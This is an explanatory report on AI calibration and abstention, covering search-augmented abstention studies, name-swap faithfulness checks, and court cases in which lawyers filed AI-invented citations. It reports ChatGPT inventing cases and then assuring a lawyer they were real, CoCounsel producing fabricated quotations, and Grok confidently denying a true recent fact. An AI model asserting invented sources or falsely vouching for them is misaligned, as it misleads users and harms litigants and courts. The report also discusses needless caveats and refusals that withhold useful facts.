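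The general threshold formula shows why a referral is often better than a probable answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong deadline costs 20 because the voter may lose the vote, and a referral is worth 0.9 because most voters will follow it. The confidence threshold is

(0.9 + 20)/(1 + 20) = 0.995.

With only a plain "I don't know" to offer, worth 0, it would be about 0.95.

The harm from a wrong date also depends on whether it is too early or too late. On 28 September, a date that is too early only makes the voter register sooner, but one that is too late could keep the voter from voting. If two credible pages disagree, the earlier date is safer to give. By 7 October the earlier date is no longer safer, because a voter who hears that registration closed on the 5th may give up while the online system is still open. The chatbot should then send the voter to the election office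 at once.

### What extra searching does

A system that finds no good page can search again. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this helps. It reports results for nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions had unknown answers, false premises or missing context, three of the kinds in AbstentionBench. With search enabled, a model could search a 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

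Answer accuracy is the share of answerable questions a model got right, and abstention accuracy is the share of unanswerable ones it abstained on. The table shows both measures without and with search. The last column is calculated from the published figures for all the individual models except Hermes3-3B.

| Kind of question | Answer accuracy | Abstention accuracy | Abstention accuracy, eight models |
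|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% | 63.1% → 63.5% |
| False premise | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% | 67.8% → 64.1% |
| Missing context | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% | 27.1% → 23.2% |
| Overall | 55.5% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 47.7% | 52.7% → 50.2% |

Xie and colleagues report an overall gain of 24.0% and a loss of 12.8%, which are relative changes equal to 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points. Most of the loss comes from Hermes3-3B, a small model whose abstention accuracy fell to 27.5% with search. The other eight models lost about 2.5 points on average and abstained on questions with unknown answers as often as before. Search still made the typical model slightly worse at abstaining, mainly on questions with false premises or missing context.

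If a right answer and a warranted abstention count equally, search does better on the published averages unless more than about 66% of questions are unanswerable. Without Hermes3-3B, that threshold rises to about 84%. The results are therefore a poor reason to turn search off, but they show that a system with search still needs to decide separately whether to answer.

The paper also measures tokens per correctness, which is the total number of units used divided by the number of correct responses, including warranted abstentions. Each token the model writes counts as one unit, each token it reads as a quarter of a unit and each search as 500 units. For example, if a model writes 100 tokens, reads 800 and searches once for each question, it uses 100 + 200 + 500 = 800 units per response. If half the responses are correct, the tokens per correctness are 1,600. Search roughly doubled the average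 tokens per correctness, from 382 to 765.

With OpenAI's o4-mini, the researchers varied the maximum number of searches from 0 to 19. Answer accuracy rose sharply with the first search and levelled off at about seven, while abstention accuracy kept falling and the cost kept rising. Raising the same model's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the cost per correct response. Answer accuracy rose by half a point, or only about three questions, and abstention accuracy fell by 1.2 points, or about seven questions.

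Search discourages abstention, probably in part because people seldom write pages about what nobody knows. Only 13% to 22% of the pages the models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer. The models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the relevant pages indicated that there was no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support one. Part of this gap may arise because questions that attract such warnings are also easier to recognize as unanswerable. When the researchers added ten artificial warnings per question to the collection, abstention accuracy rose by just 3.6 points. They suggest this was partly because the search tool ranked the warnings too low.

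Telling six of the models that abstention was acceptable worked better. It raised their average abstention accuracy from 50.2% to 60.2%, lowered answer accuracy by 1.5 points and cut the cost by about a quarter. Adding examples of good abstentions to the prompt raised abstention accuracy further, to 63.4%. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, and real users might ask a faulty question in the same way.

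The test provides little evidence about facts that change. Replacing the 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018 lowered answer accuracy by only 0.3 points, so few of the answers could have depended on recent information. Live web search gave the highest answer accuracy, 72.3%, but the lowest abstention accuracy, 46.5%. The effects are also modest compared with the uncertainty in the grading, which was done by a language model whose grades matched those of human annotators 84% of the time.

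### Testing whether the answer follows from the evidence

A chatbot may retrieve a page, cite it and still answer from memory. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this. The test replaces the names in the question and the evidence with invented ones and checks whether the answer changes to match.

Suppose a page reports that Priya Nair has replaced Tom Lund as chief executive of Halden Foods and, when asked who runs the company, a model answers "Priya Nair". The system makes a copy of the page in which Elian Voss has replaced Oren Pell at Zarvox, and asks the model who runs Zarvox. If the model answers "Elian Voss", the system translates the name back to Priya Nair, which matches the original answer.

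Suppose the page describes only the company's products, and the model answers "Tom Lund" because an old article in its training data named him. The training data contains nothing about Zarvox, so when the model is asked about Zarvox using the copy, it will probably name nobody or pick some other name. The translated answer then doesn't match the original, and the system abstains. Repeating the original question would miss this error because the model would keep answering "Tom Lund."

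The system makes k copies, each with different invented names, and calculates the share that agree with the original:

**agreement score = (number of translated answers that match the original)/k.**

Nguyen and colleagues used three copies and a threshold of 0.60, which they chose on 500 separate examples. With three copies, the score can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so the system answers if at least two copies agree. Each question therefore needs four answers from the model instead of one.

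The table shows results for GPT-5.1. The model could answer most of the questions in HotpotQA and MIRAGE, while abstaining is always right on FaithEval. FEVER tests claims against evidence that is sometimes insufficient. Sufficient Context is a rival method that judges whether the evidence contains enough information.

| Method | HotpotQA: abstained / accuracy | MIRAGE: abstained / accuracy | FaithEval: accuracy | FEVER: accuracy |
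|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1% / 93.2% | 0.6% / 91.3% | 5.1% | 62.6% |
| Sufficient Context | 14.3% / 78.2% | 49.6% / 44.7% | 70.7% | 52.1% |
| Twin Worlds | 0.3% / 93.9% | 0.5% / 93.0% | 70.1% | 65.5% |

On FaithEval, Twin Worlds abstained almost as often as Sufficient Context, and it did so without declining half of the questions in MIRAGE. It is much less effective against ordinary mistakes. It still answered about 6% of HotpotQA questions wrong, presumably because the model misread the copies in the same way as the original. Abstention can't account for most of the 1.7-point accuracy gain on MIRAGE, since the system abstained on only 0.5% of questions.

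For the voter's question, Twin Worlds would test only whether the answer follows from the page. A 2024 article that states a deadline of 7 October would pass, because the model would report whatever date each copy contained. The method also replaces names that the other checks need, such as the state election office's, so a system would have to judge the source first. Invented dates could also cause errors if the answer depends on whether a deadline has passed.

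### Events newer than the training data

A chatbot can make the opposite error and reject something true because it is new. In Full Fact's trial, Grok at first attributed an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. When asked again after the fact check appeared, it no longer attributed the remark to him but claimed that he was not the mayor. Mamdani took office in January 2026, so outdated training data may be the cause, though the trial did not establish this.

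The advice to correct false premises makes this error more likely. If a model's training data ends before an election, a question about the new mayor looks much like the question of when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, because both contradict what the model learned in training. But only the question about the mayor concerns a fact that could have changed since then.

What a model doesn't remember is evidence only about the period its training covers. Suppose a claimed event is as likely to be true as false, and the model would remember 95% of real events of that kind from before its training ended. If it remembers nothing, the probability that an older event happened falls to

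(0.5 × 0.05)/(0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.048.

If the claim is about an event after training ended, the model would have no record of it whether or not it happened, so the probability that the claim is true stays at 0.5. A system therefore needs today's date and the rough end date of its training data. It should search before disputing a claim about anything later, and if it finds nothing, it should say that it can't confirm the event.

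A chatbot that finds sound evidence may still answer from memory. Twin Worlds would detect this but respond too cautiously. Suppose the page reports Priya Nair's appointment and the model still answers "Tom Lund". In all three copies, the model has no memory to rely on, so it follows the page, and each answer translates back to Priya Nair. None of these matches the original answer, so the system abstains even though the evidence settles the question. Nguyen and colleagues do not try to distinguish the causes of a mismatch. But when the copies agree with one another and only the original differs, memory is a likely cause. A system could then reread the page or give the answer from the copies, provided the page is current and reliable.

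Breaking news is harder because true and false reports appear together, often before anyone has checked them. Full Fact's trial included an AI-generated image of the broken window on a Ryanair flight where a passenger was nearly sucked out. The incident was real, but Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said the image was real too. A chatbot that finds good reports of the incident but no source for the image should confirm the incident and abstain on whether the image is real.

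## Invented court citations and the effect of stated doubt

A reference to a court decision is easy to check. In the United States, it normally gives a volume and page in a published series, which anyone can look up on a free website. Even so, lawyers have filed briefs citing decisions that AI systems invented, and at least one relied in court on a decision they had searched for and failed to find.

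### From *Mata v. Avianca* to a lost case in 2026

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022 over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Steven Schwartz, who did the legal work for Mata, had always practised in state courts, and he used ChatGPT to research this unfamiliar question. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting document without reading any of the decisions it cited, and filed it on 1 March 2023.

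As Judge P. Kevin Castel recounts in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Avianca's lawyers reported two weeks later that they couldn't find most of the cases. The court couldn't find several of them either, so Castel ordered copies of nine. LoDuca submitted copies or excerpts of eight. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then describes how an Anish Varghese lost his seat on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. It breaks off without a conclusion and cites other decisions that don't exist. The clerk of the appeals court supposed to have issued it confirmed that it was fake.

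Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca raised the problem. He held the two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 penalty.

Nearly three years later, Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the same court dealt with a lawyer, Steven Feldman, who knew about *Mata* and had cited it. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), she describes a brief he filed in June 2025 for Affable Avenue, a defendant in a trademark dispute. The brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. A lawyer for another defendant sent Feldman a list of the errors, and Feldman asked that lawyer to check the next draft.

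When Failla ordered an explanation, Feldman's response included a passage on the scribes of ancient Ashurbanipal and a quotation attributed to *Mata* but taken from an article about the decision. In August, while the judge was already examining the citations, Feldman submitted another brief that cited a nonexistent case. Failla struck the filings of Feldman's client, Affable, and entered a default judgment against it, so Affable lost without a ruling on its arguments.

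### Why a check of a few minutes failed

Schwartz looked for the full text of *Varghese*, couldn't find it, and assumed it was unpublished or hard to access. He told the court, "I just never thought it could be made up."

The failed search was strong evidence. Suppose a lawyer is 90% sure that a decision exists, and a search finds 99% of real decisions with that kind of citation. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the decision exists is

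(0.9 × 0.01)/(0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.083.

But a person who starts at 100% confidence, as Schwartz in effect did, stays there whatever the search finds. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that its cases were real and available in the main legal databases. ChatGPT had no record of the decision to consult, so this answer added no evidence.

Feldman's checks had a similar weakness. He told Failla that he had no time to visit a law library with a full legal database. Instead he ran the brief through three rounds of review with AI tools, and he admitted that he never fully checked the citations himself. He claimed that the tools had introduced the errors during these reviews, but Failla did not believe him and concluded that AI had invented the cases originally. On either account, trying to open and read each cited decision would have exposed the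 errors.

Looking up a case can also confirm that it exists without revealing that a brief misquotes or misdescribes it. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer had drafted a criminal appeal with CoCounsel, an AI tool in the legal database Westlaw. The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The cases in the brief were real, but three quotations were not, and the brief cited one decision as reversing a longer sentence when the court had upheld that sentence. The lawyer had spent six hours working on the AI draft and missed these errors.

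Specialist tools like this one search real legal documents, which reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Those rates come from earlier versions of the tools, so they are a poor guide to current versions.

ChatGPT should have told Schwartz that it could not confirm that *Varghese* existed. When asked again, it should have explained that it could not check and that a failed search probably meant the case was not real. CoCounsel had access to the decisions, so it could have searched each one for the quoted words and removed any quotation that wasn't there. A tool that makes this comparison does not need to express doubt about the wording.

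### How many cases, and who pays

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the most widely cited list of such incidents. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November. Charlotin counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually false citations (*AI Hallucination Cases*). He leaves out fake citations unrelated to AI and, with a few exceptions, mere allegations.

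The total is therefore a count of rulings. It excludes false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge did not mention, and it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Coverage is also best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. For Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 cases by October, including suspected ones.

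The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Part of the fall may be due to delays in finding cases. The database listed 1,455 rulings on 17 May, but based on the quarterly figures, courts had issued roughly 1,600 by then, if those in the second quarter were spread evenly. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow as Charlotin finds more. Errors like those in *Farris* are also harder to spot than a nonexistent case, so errors may not have fallen as much as detected inventions.

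Most of the rulings involve people without a lawyer (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). The offending filings came most often from chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

The consequences vary widely. An Australian court dismissed the appeal of a man who had represented himself and cited fictitious authorities, but it imposed no penalty. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers in Delaware. At the upper end, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge who had already ended a case over a lawyer's false citations ordered that lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed them. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit withheld the lawyer's pay for the appeal,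 removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline.

These penalties reflect only what the lawyers lost. Affable lost its case, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's likely remedy is to sue its own lawyer for malpractice. Farris, who was challenging a prison sentence, had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs. Avianca's lawyers and a court spent time searching for seven decisions that did not exist. Castel also mentions the judges whose names appeared on opinions they never wrote. None of the three rulings penalizes the company whose system produced the false material, so a wrong answer hurts the developer only indirectly, through lost customers or reputation.

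### How readers respond to stated doubt

A warning from the system helps only if the reader acts on it. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), an early experiment on this, asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of the people help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seemed to do better because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

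Later studies show that stating doubt does not always change behaviour, and that its form matters. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared four kinds of warning about AI health information with no warning. The warnings lowered trust on every scale but did not make people less confident in their decisions about whether to rely on the answers.

*PaperTrail* (2026) describes something similar among 26 people who used an AI system to answer questions about academic papers. When the interface linked each claim to its evidence, participants reported less trust in the model, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate change. The paper also suggests that time pressure left several participants little chance to edit what the model had written, which is close to Feldman's explanation for skipping the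 law library.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people saw an AI's uncertainty about single words, about relations within its answer, or about the answer as a whole. Marking single words made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Marking relations made them click fewer links and search the web less. Apparently people relied on the system's stated uncertainty instead of checking, but a system that invents a court decision may also be wrong about which parts of its answer are doubtful.

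*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which adding explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while adding sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. A source can have this effect if it is real and the reader opens it. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are fabricated. The *Varghese* citation included a court, a year, a volume and a page number, which made it look more reliable than a plain statement of the same rule.

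### What doubt costs

Doubt can also make people ignore good answers. Suppose a system is right on 80 of 100 questions, and its users would get half of them right alone. If they follow it every time, they get 80 right. A general warning that leads them to ignore 30 answers at random lowers this to

70 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.5 = 71.

Now suppose the system expresses doubt only about its 30 weakest answers, of which 12 are right. It is right on 68 of the other 70. Users who follow those 70 answers and decide the other 30 questions themselves get 68 + 15 = 83 right, assuming they still get half of the harder questions right. They ignore as many answers as they did with the earlier warning, but they now get three more right than if they had followed every answer, instead of nine fewer.

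A standing notice that AI can make mistakes also has this problem. It applies to every answer, so it doesn't help readers choose which to check. The same can happen when a system decides whether to warn readers only by comparing the time a check takes with the time an error would waste. Suppose checking a citation takes three minutes and filing a false one wastes 20 hours of work. A check is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the citation is false exceeds 3/1,200, or 0.25%. Few models could cite from memory that reliably, so the system would have to flag nearly all its citations, and readers would probably stop noticing the flags. It makes more sense for a system with access to court records to look up the citation itself and report the result.

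Selective flags have a different drawback, because readers may take unflagged text as certain. Suppose a brief like Feldman's has 60 citations, 14 of them false, and a system flags 20, including 12 of the false ones. A lawyer who checks only those 20 spends one hour instead of three but still files two invented cases. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* found that marking single words raised agreement, possibly because the unmarked words seemed safe, though the result doesn't establish the cause. Flags can help a lawyer decide which citations in a court filing to check first, but the lawyer still has to read every case.

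### What developers ask of an unsure model

The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Express uncertainty" and asking clarifying questions when necessary among the default behaviours in the first version, in 2024. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* notes that both are guidelines in the 2025 version, which means a developer or user can override them, for example by asking for a bare answer.

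The 2025 text ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. As a rule of thumb, the model should mention its uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does, and it should take more care when the stakes are high. By default it should express uncertainty in ordinary words, not percentages.

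The ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than the next, and the choice between hedging and declining depends on that. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, declining 0, a hedged wrong answer −3 and a confident wrong answer −9. A model should then answer confidently above about 97% confidence, hedge between 79% and 97%, and decline below 79%. But a hedged mistake is less harmful than a confident one only if the hedge changes what the reader does. If readers ignore hedges, both mistakes lose 9 points, and the model should decline below 90% confidence. Above 90%, hedging only makes a right answer less useful. The experiments on readers therefore help determine when a model should hedge.

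*Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, asks Anthropic's Claude models to be calibrated, to acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when it is relevant, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than they have. It also lists needless caveats as a fault of overcautious models. A model would therefore violate this guidance by adding a routine disclaimer to a well-supported answer or by confidently citing a case it can't confirm.

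Both documents leave the model to judge when its uncertainty matters to the user. Both would have required a different answer about *Varghese* if the model could tell it was unsure, but a written rule can't give it that knowledge. The documents state what the companies intend, so they are not evidence of what the models do.

### Three replies to one legal question

Suppose someone hurt on an international flight asks whether the airline's bankruptcy extends the two-year limit for suing, which is roughly the question Schwartz was researching. The replies below are invented, and each assumes a system that recalls *Varghese* but cannot identify a source for it.

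| Kind of reply | What the system writes | When it serves the user |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | Yes. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* holds that bankruptcy pauses the limit. | Only after the system has opened a real decision and found that holding in it |
| Doubt about one citation | The limit is two years. I recall a case named *Varghese* in which bankruptcy paused it, but I can't confirm that the case exists. If you can't find it in a court database, don't rely on it. | When the user can check before acting |
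| Refusal | I can't say whether bankruptcy changes the limit, because I can't confirm any decision on it. | When the citation is the only support and the user is unlikely to check it |

The confident reply is the most useful of the three if the system has checked that the decision it cites exists, though a lawyer would still have to read the decision. Schwartz got a confident reply without that check.

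The doubt in the second reply applies to only one of its two claims. In *Mata*, nobody disputed that the Convention applied, and a user who is 23 months in needs to know about the two-year limit at once. The reply also explains how to interpret a failed search, which Schwartz got wrong. It would not have helped a lawyer who, like LoDuca, read none of the cases, and a hurried reader might copy the case name without the doubt. If the system estimates that the case is probably invented, it should leave out the name and say only that it found no authority for an extension.

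The refusal prevents a false citation but also withholds something the system knows. A lawyer with access to a legal database may lose only a few minutes. A person without a lawyer could miss the deadline while looking for help. The system would serve that person better if its refusal still included the two-year limit, advice against counting on an extension, and a referral to a legal aid service or a lawyer, none of which depends on whether *Varghese* is real.
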